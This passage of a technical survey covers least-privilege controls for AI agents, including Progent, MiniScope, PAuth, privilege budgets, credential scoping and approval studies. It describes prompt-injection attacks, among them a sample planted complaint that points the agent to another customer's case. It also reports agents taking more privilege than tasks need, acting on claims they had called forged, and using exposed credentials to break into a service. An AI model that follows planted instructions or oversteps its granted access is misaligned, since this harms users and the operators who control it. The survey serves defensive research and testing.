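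*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and treats it as an open research problem. Researchers could attach an amount to each label to show how much of the source it represents. They could also remove an input and check whether the agent's actions change, or trace the flow of information inside the model. These methods would give estimates, and an attacker could look for inputs where the estimates are wrong. Xu and colleagues' finding that most inputs left some trace in a model's reply is another reason not to drop labels freely.

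A more practical remedy is to give the model less data at once. In a CaMeL-style system, the interpreter can process each case in a separate call to the quarantined model, so one case's labels don't attach to another. For a web agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling text by the website it came from. Finer labels let the agent do more useful work but require more bookkeeping.

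AGATE records fragments of the text an agent reads and looks for them in later tool calls, instead of tracking labels through the model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, rewriting a parameter let data past the check, and AGATE refused at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Eleven scenarios are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that legitimate work often involves copying text from one place to another.

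Any system of labels therefore needs controlled exceptions. Declassification lets specified private information out, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose. The support agent's approver could declassify a reply after checking that it contains only the right customer's details. A company might endorse a delivery address from a customer's message for use on a parcel label but not as an instruction to the agent.

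An exception is easier to control if it allows only a few possible values. Suppose the company lets the agent tell a delivery firm whether an order is "open", "sent" or "cancelled". Each status message can carry at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, whereas a free-text message could contain the whole case. But a hijacked agent that could send 1,000 status messages could pass on about 1,585 bits, or nearly 200 characters of ordinary text, which is enough for a name, an address and a phone number. The exception would therefore also need a limit on the number of messages.

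Asking a person about every exception creates the approval fatigue that McKerchar warns about. Digital signatures could reduce these requests, for example by letting an agent follow technical documentation that a known supplier has signed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that a signature shows where a document came from, not that it is safe, so a policy must still specify what the signed text may influence.

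## Setting least privilege for a task

Capabilities and data labels let a company narrow an agent's access, but somebody still has to decide how narrow it should be. Doing so requires knowing in advance what the task involves, but an agent chooses its steps as it works and may discover halfway through that it needs another file or account.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". The question appears in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST also asked whether policies can change as an agent gains new tools, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. The paper lists standards that might help,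 including OAuth, but does not answer the questions. NIST's planned project would produce a practical guide for companies that run their own agents.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the privileges an agent needs can change from one request to the next. A user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is done. Within the user's GitLab session, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, but its input now contains text that strangers may have written. Clearing the input and setting a new policy would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

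Many companies avoid the problem by granting broad access at the start. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding agent with a common type of GitHub token. The token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on every repository its user can access. The agent needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. Excess permissions are also common in conventional software, and one study the paper cites found them in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows.

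### Five levels of access

A company can narrow an agent's access at five levels.

| Level | What it limits | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The tools described to the model | Leave out the web tool when a task doesn't need it |
| Allowed calls | The tools that may run at a given moment | Refuse web requests once the agent has opened a case |
| Arguments | The values a call may contain | Accept only case 18,204 |
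| Returned data | What the model sees of the result | Return the messages without the payment details |
| Sub-agents | What the agent can pass to its helpers | Give a translating agent one message and no tools |

Many developers restrict only which tools an agent can use. The agent frameworks audited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* let developers choose which tools to expose but don't authorise each call by default, so an agent with a payment tool could pay anyone any amount. A fixed limit on the amount only partly solves this. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that an agent told to pay $100 isn't authorised to pay $499 just because its limit is $500.

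*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox for the last two levels. A long-lived agent keeps the user's personal details and creates a temporary agent for each task. A filter passes the temporary agent only the details the task requires, and the temporary agent disappears when the task ends, along with any instruction an attacker has planted in it. The filter learns its policy from the outcomes of earlier tasks, so it can make mistakes. A separate firewall with fixed rules checks all traffic with outside services.

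*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a program that limits the access coding agents pass to their helpers. Before the agent reads any text from the code repository, CapScope predicts what access the task will need. That prediction sets the limit for the whole task, and each helper's access must fall within it.

### Progent

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the rules for each task. People can add general rules that apply to every task, and the model can't override those. The process is as follows:

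1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes the first policy, P. At this point it has seen nothing from outside.
2. Ordinary code checks each call against P.
3. After a call, the model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the result of the call. If it might, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, P′.
4. An SMT solver, a program that can test whether one logical rule implies another, compares the two policies.
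5. Progent adopts P′ automatically if it allows nothing that P forbids. Otherwise, someone has to approve it.

If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the condition for automatic adoption is

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. Allowing this would expand the policy, so the change needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows, without approval, to allow posting only to that user. If a later message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the policy would have to expand again, and the approver could refuse.

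With agents running on GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

These results provide little evidence about the solver, because the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The protection therefore came from the policies that the model wrote. Without any updates, the first policy brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed that this person was careful about security. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

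GPT-4o is also easy to attack by current standards. *ATrust* (2026) measured an attack success rate of 46.7% for GPT-4o without a defence, compared with 8.3% for the newer Kimi-K2.5. Shi and colleagues found a smaller benefit for Claude Sonnet 4, whose attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Tests can avoid this dependence on the model by assuming that the attack has already succeeded. *Bounded Agents* does this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call and checking whether the controls stop it.

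Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which persuade a travel agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel.

### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses permissions with an exact calculation, whereas Progent uses a model. MiniScope starts from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already publish. Each scope allows a set of methods, such as reading or deleting a message. MiniScope places one scope below another in a hierarchy if the second allows everything the first does.

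The agent submits a plan listing the methods it intends to call. MiniScope then chooses scopes by solving

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v

where x_v is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and at least one selected scope must allow each planned call. The cost of a scope depends on how many methods it allows. The calculation is necessary because several scopes may allow the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods.

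The user can refuse the selected scopes or allow them once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope gives the agent a session token and keeps the real credentials itself. It checks each call against the granted scopes before forwarding it.

To test the calculation, the researchers generated requests for ten real applications and had language models choose the scopes instead. Commercial models found the smallest set of scopes 70% to 83% of the time, and open-weight models did so 20% to 34% of the time. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

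The researchers also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered features for reading email, but its permissions covered 50 methods, including ones that modify and delete messages. The smallest set of permissions that would have been enough covered 32 methods.

MiniScope's evaluation doesn't include an attack success rate or a count of completed tasks. MiniScope finds the least access that the agent's plan needs, but a planted instruction may have altered that plan. The user has a chance to notice if the altered plan needs a new scope, but MiniScope allows any plan that stays within the granted scopes, whatever the arguments to its tool calls are.

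"Least" can also be ambiguous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. For example, one scope may allow reading every calendar and another editing a single calendar, so that neither contains the other. Adding up methods scope by scope can also mislead, because it counts shared methods twice. Suppose two narrow scopes allow five methods each, four of them shared, and a broader scope allows eight. The narrow pair adds up to 10, so this calculation would favor the broad scope, although the pair allows only six different methods.

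### PAuth

PAuth, developed by Sharma and colleagues, narrows access to exact arguments, including values that nobody knows when the task starts. Suppose a user writes, "If my credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my bank account." No fixed permission could state the amount in advance. PAuth handles the task as follows:

1. The user checks and signs the text of the task, which goes to both the card company and the bank.
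2. At each company, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model sees the task and the descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the web or the agent.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part of the program that determines each call the company should receive, and turns it into rules.
4. The card company returns the balance, $1,200, with a digital signature that the agent can't forge.
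5. The bank checks the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000 and calculates a quarter of it. It accepts a payment of $300 to the card company. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, the bank asks the user.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 scripted calls that changed an amount or recipient, used an unnecessary tool or skipped a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them, so the protection still depends on the user's answer.

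In their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interruption. The other 29 left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere, and all ran once the researchers rewrote them. One task originally asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels". The new version gave her name and email address and listed the channels. Somebody has to find those details before the task starts, and finding them may be much of the work the user wanted the agent to do.

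Every company involved has to translate the task, at an average cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per translation, depending on the model. Each company also sees the full text of the task, including parts that concern the others.

### Filtering tools at each step

A tool can also stay hidden from the model until the agent needs it. AgenTRIM, one of the systems reviewed in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), filters tools at each step. Iyer and Babu (2026) describe such a method in detail in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. An agent summarising an email doesn't need a tool that sends or deletes messages, so their program hides such tools from it.

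Someone first describes what each tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. At each step, the program looks for the best sequence of tools that leads to the goal, scoring each sequence by

number of tools + λ × total risk

Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change has a risk of 1, and an irreversible or external action has a risk of 4. With the default λ of 2, one tool with a risk of 4 adds as much to the score as eight extra steps. The program shows the model a risky tool only when the tool is on the chosen path and its authorisation, such as a confirmed recipient, is in place.

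On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, the method eliminated the high-risk calls that planted instructions requested, and agents still completed tasks that needed authorisation. These results held across seven commercial and open models. But the method failed when an attacker could forge the authorisation. In one of their examples, reading an email makes the sending tool available, which is safe only if the confirmation comes from verified information about the message and not from its text. The method also doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool is visible.

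### Putting a price on privilege

Agents often pick a more powerful tool than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time. They propose elastic least privilege, which shows the agent how much privilege each choice would require, so that it can prefer one that requires less.

The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

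ρ = s × Σ h · w

The sum covers all the access the agent has borrowed. The weight w could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. In that case, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the properties and 3 when it has two, and the agent can never acquire the third. A property stays with the session even after the agent returns the access that introduced it, because the model may still have the data in its input.

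In a worked example, a coding agent has to repair a public program. It borrows read access to find the fault, adds write access for six minutes, and then returns both, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240 units.

In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before it runs out of budget, but it can't publish anything because that would complete the forbidden combination. The budget alone would not have prevented the leak, since sending out a file takes only seconds.

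Both examples come from a short simulation with illustrative numbers. Parkinson and colleagues report no benchmark results, and the first question on their research agenda is whether real agents would respond to the prices. An agent might ignore the prices, or save budget by leaving its task unfinished. The budget and the forbidden combinations would still apply in either case, as long as every route to a resource goes through the program that issues access.

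### Comparing the mechanisms

The researchers used different tests, so the results in this table don't rank the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Who writes the policy | When it applies | What it costs | Attacks | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, within any general rules people have written | Every call, with updates during the task | Extra model calls, and approval of expansions | 39.9% succeeded without it, 1.0% with it | About the same |
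| MiniScope | A solver, from published scopes and the agent's plan | When a plan needs new scopes, then at every call | 1% to 6% more time, and confirmations | Not measured | Not measured |
| PAuth | A model at each company, from the signed task | Every call | Up to about $0.04 per task for each company, and precise wording | All 634 scripted calls blocked | 71 of 100 tasks without interruption, or 100 after rewording |
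| Iyer and Babu's filter | People who describe the tools | Before each step | Describing every tool | No targeted high-risk calls while authorisation was sound | Maintained where tasks needed authorisation |
| Elastic least privilege | The owner and the security team | When the agent borrows access, and for as long as it holds it | Setting prices and handling exceptions | No experiment | No experiment |

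### Credentials that expire with the task

A narrow policy in the harness does little good if the agent can find a broad credential and use it through a route the policy doesn't cover. An issuer can create a short-lived credential when the task starts and restrict it to the resources and actions the task needs. The system that holds the data then enforces those limits itself. GitHub, for example, offers tokens that cover only named repositories and expire after one hour.

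Ideally, the agent never sees the credential. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however well it reasons. This is true of the withheld credential, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials that other people had left exposed.

A one-hour token for a five-minute task stays valid for 55 minutes after the task ends, and an attacker could use it during that time. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over time. Every call may pass its check while the agent keeps access it has finished using. Parkinson and colleagues would limit read access to 60 minutes and write access to 20, and let the agent return either one early.

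Very short-lived credentials also cause problems. A long task has to renew them, and a cached token may still work briefly after the issuer revokes it.

### When a model writes the policy

Progent and PAuth both have a language model write the policy, so the policy may contain the model's mistakes. If the model also reads text from strangers, an attacker may be able to influence the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this concern about Progent's updates and notes that people also make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

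Writing the policy before the agent reads anything untrusted prevents an attacker from influencing the policy. PAuth and CapScope do this, as does Progent for its first policy. The model can still misunderstand an honest request, and a policy fixed at the start can't account for what the agent learns later. Progent's solver makes later changes safer because a manipulated model can't expand the policy without approval. Even with automatic approval, planted text that asked for looser rules raised Progent's attack success rate only slightly.

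PAuth requires the model's translation to follow a grammar, and authorises nothing if the translation breaks that grammar three times in a row. Two of the researchers inspected the rules for all 100 tasks and found them correct. Sharma and colleagues argue that a wrong translation would nearly always block a legitimate call, because a harmful call would get through only if its recipient and amount happened to match the faulty rule. That argument doesn't cover a missing condition. If the model left out "if my balance is over $1,000", the rule would still name the correct recipient and fraction but would allow the payment when the balance was $800.

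Other proposals would verify more of the system. Christodorescu and colleagues call for policy languages that support formal reasoning, so that software can work out how a new rule changes an agent's overall access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest model checking the program that issues credentials. A model checker explores every sequence of requests up to a chosen length and reports any that breaks a rule, for example by producing a forbidden combination.

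These methods compare one formal statement with another. They can show that a new policy is no broader than the old one, or that an issuer follows its rules, but not that the first policy matches what the user meant. A person can check that by reading the policy, if it is short enough to understand.

Limits written by people can restrict the effects of the remaining errors. Noyan combines an access ceiling for each role, a classifier that selects access for the task, and a list of access combinations that no task may have. If the classifier makes a mistake, the agent still can't exceed the ceiling. But the ceiling has to cover every task in the role, so in the worst case the agent has nearly as much access as under a conventional broad grant.

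### The support agent with less access

The company that runs the support agent can avoid much of this difficulty because its tasks are so similar. It makes three changes:

- The harness takes the next case from the queue and gives the agent a reference to that case only. It also fills in the customer's address on any reply.
- A proxy lets the agent fetch pages from three hosts, which carry the company's help pages, a delivery firm's tracking pages and a manufacturer's manuals.
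- The nightly job stops copying the agent's notes and sends the partner company a file written by staff.

A model doesn't have to write the policy, because ordinary code has the case number before the agent starts. Progent could enforce the same limit on case numbers, but MiniScope normally couldn't, because a scope for opening cases would cover all 40,000. PAuth would require approval for every reply and note, because it can't predict text that a model composes. A strict Rule of Two ceiling would stop the agent from drafting a reply, because a case contains both private data and a stranger's text.

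The changes affect the three leak paths differently:

| Path | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cases → model → web | Any case could reach any website | One case per session could reach three hosts |
| cases → model → notes → sync job → partner | Any case could reach the partner | No path |
| cases → model → outbox → approver → customer | A reply could include another customer's details | A reply could include staff comments from the customer's own case |

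The change to the nightly job reduces the number of connected pairs in the graph from 51 to 37. The other two changes remove no pairs, because the graph records whether data can flow but not how much. To show their effects, the analyst can split the cases into the current one and the other 39,999, and the web into the three hosts and everything else. Within a session, a search from the other cases then reaches nothing, and no path leads to the rest of the web.

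The details of the new limits are easy to get wrong. The proxy has to check redirects and DNS lookups as well as the first address. If the agent can post to a public forum on the manufacturer's site, a stranger could read what it writes there. Allowing only the pages with the manuals would be safer.

False notes and misleading replies are still possible, and the one-case limit applies only within each session. If the agent handles 500 cases a day and reads the same poisoned manual in every session, it could send details from all 500 to the permitted hosts. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit the combined effect of many permitted calls as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

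The company loses some useful work. The agent can't follow a customer's link to a photograph of a broken product or look up a fault on an unfamiliar manufacturer's site. The partner no longer receives the agent's observations unless an employee copies them into the new file.

The agent also can't detect that 30 customers have reported the same fault, which may be the most serious loss. A separate tool could count complaints by product and return only the totals. When the details matter, an employee could start a session with references to several cases, but would have to check the replies for other customers' information.

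## Checking whether the limits hold in use

The company that runs the support agent now believes that each session can read only one case, the agent can contact only three hosts, and nothing it writes reaches the partner. Those beliefs come from reading settings and code, and any could be wrong. The company can test whether the limits stop a harmful action. The graph doesn't show how agents and people use the access that remains, but the company can learn this from logs and experiments.

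### Following each path with a planted instruction

OpenAI recommends hiding harmful instructions in otherwise useful material, following the path to the affected system, and confirming there that a boundary limited the outcome. The material should be realistic. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which relies on a plausible story. For the support agent, a tester might write a complaint about a leaking kettle and add that a neighbour reported the same fault in case 31,877 and would like a joint reply. The test has six steps:

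1. Choose a path, including any that the company believes it has closed, and write down the effect that must not happen.
2. Put an invented record containing a unique phrase at the start of the path, so that the phrase is easy to find if it turns up elsewhere.
3. Plant the instruction where a stranger could have written it, and run the agent on an ordinary task.
4. Check whether the model read the instruction, whether it attempted the forbidden call, and whether the effect occurred in the system at the end of the path.
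5. If the model made no attempt, send the forbidden call from the agent's position with the agent's credentials.
6. Run a legitimate task to check that the agent can still do its job.

The fifth step matters because a model that ignores the planted text never tests the boundary. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) reports this problem with `gpt-6.1-sol`, an OpenAI model. The planted text reached the model in 141 of 144 sessions, but the model never attempted the attack. Liu therefore treats the blocking rate for that model as undefined, not 100%. Three other models also made no attempt in 209 conclusive tests.

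A boundary's effect is easier to see when the model is less resistant to attack. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) counted attempts and effects separately for two small Qwen2.5 models. Behind a monitor that restricted each call to what the task needed, the models attempted the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks achieved their goal. All the successes came from one task, in which the agent put a false statement in a report it had permission to write.

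When the researchers also marked untrusted text and added a detector, the larger model stopped attempting the attacks. This combination gave the best protection in the test, but the monitor had nothing to block and so went untested. Testers should therefore also try each layer with the others switched off. *AgentSecBench* (2026) also notes that a low attack success rate may show only that the tested model resisted, not that the defence closed the route.

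A model can say it suspects a forgery and still act on it, so its stated suspicion isn't a boundary either. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that in 25 of 509 executed calls, the model said in the same response that the claim behind the call was forged. Some other models stopped once they had detected a forgery.

| Did the model or the tester make the forbidden call? | Did the effect occur? | What the test shows |
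|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing about the boundary |
| Yes | No, and the log shows a refusal | The boundary stopped this version of the call |
| Yes | No, but the run crashed or timed out | Nothing until someone repeats it |
| Yes | Yes | The limit failed |

A boundary that stops one version of a call may let another through. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 variants that would achieve an attacker's goal, such as adding a second recipient to an email or putting a trusted host's name in the username part of a web address. A list of permitted tools would have let 27 through. Simple checks on the arguments would have let through 18, while stricter checks would have let through 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. The real models didn't vary their calls in this way, and the simple and strict checks performed about equally well against them, so a test without the variants would have missed the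 difference between the two kinds of check.

For the support agent, the forced calls might be these:

| Limit | Call to force | Where to look for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| One case per session | Request case 31,877 | The database's log and the tool's response |
| Three hosts | Contact a fourth host directly, through a redirect and by DNS lookup | A server that the tester controls |
| Notes stay inside the company | Write a unique phrase in the notes | The file that the partner receives next morning |
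| A person approves each reply | Send a reply straight to the mail server | The tester's own mailbox |

The company should also test how it stops an agent. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A tester can end a task and revoke its credential partway through, then try the old token and check whether delegated work is still running.

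### A benchmark for the software that runs tools

Liu's main benchmark tests the runtime, the software that receives an agent's tool calls and decides whether to carry them out. A script sends the harmful calls, so the results don't depend on whether a model would make them. Liu defines eight invariants, which are conditions that must hold whatever the model does:

1. A tool's description never grants access.
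2. A person's approval counts only if the agent also has permission for the action.
3. The runtime checks the resource that the tool will actually open, whatever name the caller gives.
4. A permission belongs to an identified caller, who may hold it by delegation.
5. A permission covers only the stated action and resource, and it ends when it expires or someone revokes it.
6. An explicit transfer of data must satisfy the rules for both its source and its destination.
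7. Each refusal leaves a record of that particular attempt.
8. An approval applies to one request and works only once.

Liu ran 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows on five set-ups:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No authorisation checks | 18 | 25 |
| Checks on connections and ownership, with an operator who approves everything | 11 | 24 |
| The same checks, with an operator who declines every high-risk request | 3, and 1 inconclusive | 14 |
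| A central runtime that enforces the eight invariants | 0 | 25 |
| A separate gateway and server that enforce the eight invariants | 0 | 25 |

Refusing every high-risk request blocked much of the legitimate work and still let some attacks through, because those attacks used routes that sent the operator no approval request. Liu designed the invariants, the attacks and both programs that scored perfectly, so the perfect scores are less impressive than they look. They show that two different designs can enforce the same rules, but not how secure other companies' servers are.

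Liu also tested the benchmark itself by removing 16 checks from the central runtime, one at a time. In seven cases, no additional attack succeeded. Six of those removals had still created a vulnerability, which Liu found with tests aimed at the missing check, and the seventh affected only record-keeping. A company can similarly switch off a limit in a copy of its own system and rerun its tests. If they all still pass, none of them was testing that limit.

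### What a check on one call cannot see

A runtime that checks each call separately can approve every step of a leak. Liu showed this on real MCP servers with a script that could read a secret and write to a permitted destination, but wasn't supposed to write the secret there. Both calls passed their checks, so the secret leaked, as it had with no controls.

Liu compared two remedies. A session budget restricts where the agent can write or send anything once it has read a secret. A sealed read gives the agent a reference to the secret instead of its text, and the runtime checks the secret's label when the agent passes the reference on.

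| Scripted action | Check on each call | Session budget | Sealed read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Copy a secret to a permitted outside address | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Save a secret in a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
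| Send a secret that the caller already knew | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret that has a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

Neither remedy suits the support agent well. The model has to read a case to answer it, so a sealed read would prevent it from answering. A session budget would stop the agent from looking up a manual after opening a case. So the agent can still send the current case to one of the three permitted hosts, and tests of single calls wouldn't reveal this. OpenAI recommends treating tests of combined tools as security tests in their own right.

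The last row of the table is a reason to test the labels as well as the controls. A tester can put invented customer details in places where the company doesn't expect any, such as an attachment or a free-text field, and check whether the system labels them as private.

### Legitimate work that the limits block

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that operators find it harder to notice false denials, in which a control blocks legitimate work, than attacks that a control lets through. A false denial may make the agent seem less useful, and people may work around it without telling anyone.

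In Liu's first test with live models, the permissions came from a reference solution for each task. The two controllers refused 40 calls unrelated to an attack. Most differed from the reference in a date or time (15), a channel name (10), a title (8) or the way a city was written (5). In 13 sessions, the agent failed a task it had completed without the controls. In a follow-up with no attacks, agents completed 68 of 69 tasks without controls, but 60 of 68 and 59 of 67 with them.

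Liu later examined 241 refused writes from both tests and found only one that would have had the same result as the reference action. Looser formatting rules would therefore have made little difference. But a meeting with a different title may be just as useful to the person who asked for it. Liu accepts that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether a call was legitimate, so someone who knows the work has to judge a sample of refusals.

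Limits can also help an agent finish its work. The smaller model that Aljumaily and colleagues tested often took unauthorised actions without any attack. With the task-bound monitor blocking those actions, the agent completed 71% of ordinary tasks, up from 50%. The larger model completed 99% with or without the monitor.

### Which tool the agent chooses

An agent may use more access than a task needs without crossing any boundary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that Parkinson and colleagues cited in their proposal for pricing privilege. In each of 544 scenarios, an agent had six tools. Any of them could complete the task, but three carried more privilege than the others. For instance, an agent could answer a question about a meeting with a tool that reads only the calendar or one that also reads email and files.

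The researchers made the weaker tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted a failure if the agent used a stronger tool within five turns, before trying all the weaker ones. Of the 11 models, Qwen3-8B failed most often, in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed in less than 10%.

GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool much more often after errors. It did so immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Whether those 35 are failures is debatable, because an agent whose first two tools had failed might reasonably doubt the third.

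Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Prompts.* They told agents to prefer weaker tools and retry before escalating. This reduced the rate, but the effect faded as errors accumulated.
- *General safety training.* Training against harmful requests made two small models much safer on a standard test, but had little benefit here. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the other.
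- *Targeted training.* They trained models on examples of sensible tool choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with weaker tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability.

The targeted training used different scenarios from the test but the same design, so it may help less in scenarios designed differently. Even after training, Qwen3-8B took too much privilege in more than a quarter of scenarios. A company that removes unnecessary tools doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid them. To find out whether an agent takes too much privilege, a tester can make a narrow tool fail and watch what the agent tries next.

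### What people approve

Many limits depend on a person's decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment comparing three ways of making such decisions. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

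Participants in the first group decided on every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run automatically and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Group | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach actions that went ahead |
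|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | 34 | 18 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Participants' own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60%) |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The gap with automatic review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The model in the automatic review group referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would block overreach on its own.

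The rules protected people less because most rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. During the day, these rules referred 199 overreach actions to participants, who approved 133 (67%). "Allow" rules let another 15 through, and "never" rules blocked 31. Every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule for that information would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, and participants didn't know in advance which actions the rule would cover.

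Yan can't say why this group approved so many requests. Approval rates may differ partly because participants who chose "never" didn't receive those prompts, which left the more permissive participants to answer them. But that can't explain the overall result, because the 60% takes into account the actions that "never" rules blocked.

The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or data. Yan also assigned all of the last recruits to the group that wrote rules, although the result was similar among earlier recruits. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, so a survey of users wouldn't have shown the difference in protection.

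An "ask" rule leaves the decision to whoever answers the prompt, so it should count as a limit on the maximum completed effect only if that person actually refuses harmful requests.

### Whether applications ask, and how much an approval covers

Majeed and colleagues found that most open-source applications that use MCP servers run tools without asking for approval. The most common combination of controls, in 40.0% of applications, was a log and a list of enabled tools, without an approval step. Another 20.0% had neither a list nor an approval step, so the model could run any connected tool. The researchers read source code and didn't observe people using the applications, so they couldn't tell how often anyone refused a request.

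An application that asks the user to approve an agent's actions may offer only two kinds of approval, once or always. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes graded consent, in which an approval can cover something in between. When an agent tries to search a file, for example, the paper's program, ConLeash, lets the user approve searches of that file alone or of the folder that contains it.

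ConLeash describes each call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does. It then compares the call with what the user has already approved. The call runs without a prompt if it stays within an earlier approval on all four counts. Otherwise, it needs a new decision. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and no approval can override them.

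On 984 test sequences, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls run without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that exceeded what the user had approved. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating the consent process, so real use may be harder. The researchers also replayed 50 sessions recorded by six developers. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 calls they had identified as exceeding an earlier approval. "Always allow" for a tool or server caught none, and Claude Code's automatic mode caught six. Automatic mode checks for inherently dangerous actions, so it would not stop a routine deletion in a folder that the user had never approved.

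Sixteen people then tried ConLeash. Before the test, 13 of them said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. With ConLeash, 46.3% of their decisions were lasting approvals with a limited scope, whereas 13.3% of decisions in the ordinary interface were unlimited "always allow" approvals. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions they wrote, and the other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

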